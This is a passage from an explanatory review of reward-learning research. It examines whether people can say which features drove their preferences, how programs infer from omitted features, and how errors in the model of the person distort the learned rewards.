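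In the main study, ten students with driving experience answered 20 queries of each type according to their own preferences. The program learned one set of weights from comparisons alone and another from comparisons with feature queries. The students then chose between the paths that the two sets produced in ten new traffic situations. They picked the path based on feature queries 74 percent of the time and rated it as closer to what they wanted.

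This is evidence that people can say something useful about which feature mattered to them. It doesn't show how accurate their answers were, because the two versions of the program also showed them different pairs. Each feature query also required an extra answer, so a fairer test might have given the version without these queries more plain comparisons, so that both took the same time.

### Inferring from what people leave out

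Peng and colleagues try to learn from the features people don't mention as well as the ones they do. In their mushroom task, people compare whole mushrooms, compare single features, and describe in words which features were important to their choice. The program treats every other feature as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new training pairs by swapping the values of those features and keeping the same winner.

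If someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B for its colour and doesn't mention weight, the program adds a pair with their weights swapped and still records A as the winner. If the mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions only one, the other five can be swapped in 31 combinations, so one answer can produce 31 extra pairs.

In simulations with perfect answers, the program needed fewer examples than one that used only comparisons of whole mushrooms. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered. Peng and colleagues also tested the method on flights with eight features, such as price and number of stops. They used descriptions from an earlier study in which researchers had assigned people preferences to convey in writing. A language model turned each description into a list of relevant features, and the method again did better than comparisons alone.

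Finally, 36 people recruited online, in three groups of 12, answered queries about mushrooms. Their answers also trained more accurate reward functions when they included comparisons of features and descriptions. But the researchers had given participants the weights and taught them to calculate each mushroom's tastiness. The study therefore shows that people can pass on weights they have been told, but it doesn't show whether they know their own.

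People who wrote descriptions didn't find the task significantly harder or slower than people who only compared whole mushrooms, but people who compared features without writing descriptions did. This is odd because the people who wrote descriptions also had to compare features. Each group had only 12 people, so the difference may be due more to who was in each group than to the questions.

### When silence doesn't mean indifference

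Even an honest answer can produce false training pairs. Suppose the flat-hunter gives rent a weight of 0.5, commute 0.3 and size 0.2, and flat B costs £970 a month. B is then worth 6.7 points and A 5.6, and the commute contributes most to B's lead. The flat-hunter picks B and says "the commute". The program swaps the sizes of the flats and records that B still wins, although A is now worth 6.2 points and B 6.1. The flat-hunter left out size because it mattered less than the commute, but the program treats it as if it didn't matter at all.

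A developer could instead ask people which features made no difference, and swap only those. Peng and colleagues decided not to ask this because the question seemed redundant and the list of irrelevant features could be long. As a precaution, they used only values that appeared in the original pair, which assumes that a feature is irrelevant to that choice but not in general.

Swapping also fails when people value an outcome as a whole, as in Peng and colleagues' example of the football and the basketball. The diner from earlier values fish with white wine at 10 points and meat with red at 9, so they pick the fish and may say that the dish decided it. If the program then swaps the wines, it records that the diner prefers fish with red to meat with white, although they value the first at 4 and the second at 5.

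People's feedback on AI responses can also leave out features that affect their ratings. In PRISM, ratings depended on features that the survey never asked about, such as length, refusals and formatting, and people rarely raised some of these on their own. Chen and colleagues detected complaints about refusal or evasion from only 3 percent of participants, and mentions of formatting from 12 percent. A program that treated silence as indifference would treat 97 percent of participants as if they didn't mind refusals.

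PRISM's participants wrote general feedback and weren't asked to list everything that had affected their choice, so this isn't a direct test of the method. The program that searched the feedback probably missed some comments too. But asking a better question wouldn't fully solve the problem. Longer responses tend to seem more informative, so changing a response's length could change the quality that someone named. Peng and colleagues also point out that swapping features in text is difficult.

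Their inference also assumes that people choose what to mention in order to teach the program. Milli and Dragan (2019) examined a similar assumption about demonstrations in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on grass. A person trying to teach the robot that grass is allowed will walk on the grass, but someone who is just going somewhere may take either route. If they stay on the pavement, a robot that assumes they are teaching will be too quick to conclude that grass is forbidden.

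Milli and Dragan proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a learning program that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher does at least as badly as one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person. They also used data from 60 people who crossed a grid where some tile colours lost them points, half of whom knew that a learner would see their route. A program that assumed people were only trying to score well identified the penalised colours at least as well as one that assumed they were teaching, even when they were trying to teach. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70 percent of the people trying to teach better than the other model did.

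By analogy, treating an omission as weak evidence is safer. The answer model from the driving study already does this. After the flat-hunter names the commute, the program still assigns a 26 percent probability to the weights that favour size.

### Telling people what to attend to

Merker and colleagues direct people's attention before they choose, instead of asking for a reason afterwards. Their coffee-carrying robot first estimates which features people taught well in their demonstrations, which they taught poorly and which are irrelevant to the task, such as distance from an apple. It keeps its weights for the well-taught features, discards those for the poorly taught ones and assumes that those for the irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then asks people to compare the movements that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, which tend to differ in the poorly taught features.

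In simulations, this corrected starting point improved the robot's performance over the standard method by an average of 13 percent after five comparisons and 11 percent after ten. The robot can also add an instruction to focus on the feature it is uncertain about.

Twelve people tried the four combinations of old or corrected starting point, with or without the instruction. After ten comparisons, each change had significantly improved the learned reward function, by about the same amount, and the robot did best with both. The instruction also made the comparisons easier and lowered people's reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

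However, participants didn't feel that the instruction helped them express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer having it. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

The researchers had told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. They had also told the robot which feature it had learned poorly from the demonstrations, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature itself. Like the mushroom study, it tested whether people could convey goals they had been given.

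Asking for comparisons seems to take less physical effort from people than asking for demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier study by the same team, the robot named the uncertain feature and then asked for new demonstrations. People rated the physical demand of giving demonstrations at 31.7 out of 100, compared with 3.8 for answering comparisons. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant.

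### Does attention reveal a weight or inflate it?

Someone who follows the instruction exactly will pick whichever movement stays farther from the laptop, whether they care about the laptop a lot or a little. Their answers show whether they prefer more or less distance from the laptop, but not how much they care about that distance compared with keeping the mug upright.

The program may still infer a large weight from the answers. Suppose the movements in each pair differ by one unit of distance. With β at 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose the greater distance all ten times is only 4 percent for a weight of 1, but 62 percent for a weight of 3. Ten identical answers are therefore stronger evidence for the larger weight, although someone with a small weight who followed the instruction would have given the same answers.

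In simulations by Merker and colleagues, when only one feature was poorly learned from the demonstrations and the instruction kept attention on it, performance peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. The squares of the weights can't add up to more than 1, so raising one weight eventually shrinks the others. If the true weights are 0.6 for distance from the person and 0.8 for distance from the laptop, raising the first to 0.95 leaves at most 0.31 for the second.

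People who ignore the instruction and balance all the features, as one participant liked to do, cause a different error, because the program attributes their whole choice to the named feature. The instruction is therefore most useful at the start, when the robot may not yet have learned whether people prefer more or less of the feature. To learn how much the feature matters to them, the robot then needs pairs of options that trade it off against other features, and people who consider both sides of the trade-off. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

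When people teach a system their own preferences, asking them which feature mattered might also change what they want. In the vaccine experiment, a feature affected people's ratings more when it was the only one they saw. A developer could check for this by having people make similar choices a week later without asking about features. If the feature they had named then mattered much less to their choices, the question had probably inflated its importance.

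### Features missing from the list

All these questions depend on a list of features. A passenger who cares about smooth braking can't say so if the list includes only speed, position and distance, and may pick speed as the closest match. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines the wider problem of programs that are wrong about which answers a person could have given. In the worst case, the program mistakes good feedback for the worst possible feedback and moves strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants. Adding "something else" to the list would sometimes show the developer that a feature was missing, but "I don't know" wouldn't, because people may also say it when several features contributed equally.

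Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tested whether a program could find features that a list had left out. Fifteen licensed drivers made 100 choices between simulated paths according to their own preferences, then another 75 to test the program's predictions. The researchers began with four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A neural network then learned a fifth feature from each person's choices. Adding it improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 percent.

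For one driver, the extra feature favoured a position to the left of another car and, in a later version, ahead of it. A question about the four original features would have missed that preference. But most of the learned features combined speed, heading and distance in ways that have no simple name, so a developer couldn't easily ask about them. Some of the improvement may also have come from describing the original features better, for example by penalising small changes in heading more sharply.

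A robot can ask someone to demonstrate a feature it is missing instead of guessing it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that carries a cup over a laptop until someone pushes its arm away. If the robot's existing features can't explain the push, it asks for "feature traces". To give one, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the problem is greatest, and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions.

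A neural network then learns a feature that decreases along each trace. Because every position should score higher than all later ones, a trace with 21 positions provides 210 comparisons. The robot then uses the original push to estimate the new feature's weight. In a longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people can also teach every feature this way before teaching the robot how to combine them.

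Bobu and colleagues assume that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what they were correcting. That is more plausible than assuming people know why they preferred one of two chatbot answers, since a correction is usually deliberate. It is less certain that a push that the robot's existing features can't account for means a feature is missing, because the person may have pushed clumsily or may want different things on different days.

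Pushing a robot's arm to correct it also changes several things at once. Moving the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge and a nearby cup. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests keeping the robot's movement fixed and letting the person rearrange the scene until they find the movement acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must have been the problem.

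In their test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the programs could learn which object mattered from corrections to the arm. One program did learn to avoid the laptop when it was given changes to the scene instead. Having people change the scene is a promising way to find out what matters to them without asking them to put it into words. But the researchers produced all the examples themselves and have yet to test whether other people would move only the object they care about.

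### When the model of the person is wrong

Each of these programs relies on a formula for how people answer, and real people will never match it exactly. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that misunderstanding people's irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. Unless a program accounts for this, it will assume the person considered both and infer that the nearby reward is almost as good as the other, or better.

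The same could be true of feature queries. A program can still learn from someone's answer if it accounts for their tendency to give the more respectable of two reasons, but it will learn the wrong weights if it treats the answer as accurate.

It is less clear how accurate the model needs to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the reward function. Under further assumptions, though, the error in the reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In the experiments, models that were closer to people's real behaviour consistently produced better reward functions.

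Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behaviour better overall and still lead to worse conclusions about what they want. Suppose that only people who care most about the commute ever say "commute", while people with either priority may say "location". Predicting more accurately how often people say "commute" doesn't help the program interpret that answer, since it already has only one explanation. The accuracy of the program's conclusions depends on how well the model predicts who says "location". Developers should therefore check whether a new model of the user makes the program behave better, not just whether it predicts more answers.

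### Teaching one's own preferences

Researchers have to let people teach their own preferences to learn whether they know their own weights. The driving study with feature queries did this, and so did *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025). Its 12 participants compared situations in which a robot carried a more or less sharp utensil, and said in which one the robot better respected a named feature, such as its distance from a person. They answered 100 of these questions for each of two features. They then rated the original version of the feature and versions trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers, without knowing which was which.

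People rated all the trained versions as closer to their preferences than the original. The ratings improved significantly between 25 and 50 answers, then levelled off. This is good evidence that people can answer questions about how their preference for a single feature changes with the situation. But the original version was easy to beat because it ignored how sharp the utensil was, and the questions didn't test trade-offs between features.

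Participants wanted different things. Six shared the same general preference about distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. But in the driving experiment with the extra learned feature, the four original features led the program to recommend almost the same path to nearly every driver.

That similarity matters for the 74 percent result in the study by Basu and colleagues. If the students all wanted roughly the same kind of driving, their answers may have helped the program learn what most people like without revealing their individual preferences. The researchers could have tested this by showing each student the path learned from another student's answers as well. If students preferred the path based on their own answers, that would be much stronger evidence that they knew what they individually cared about.
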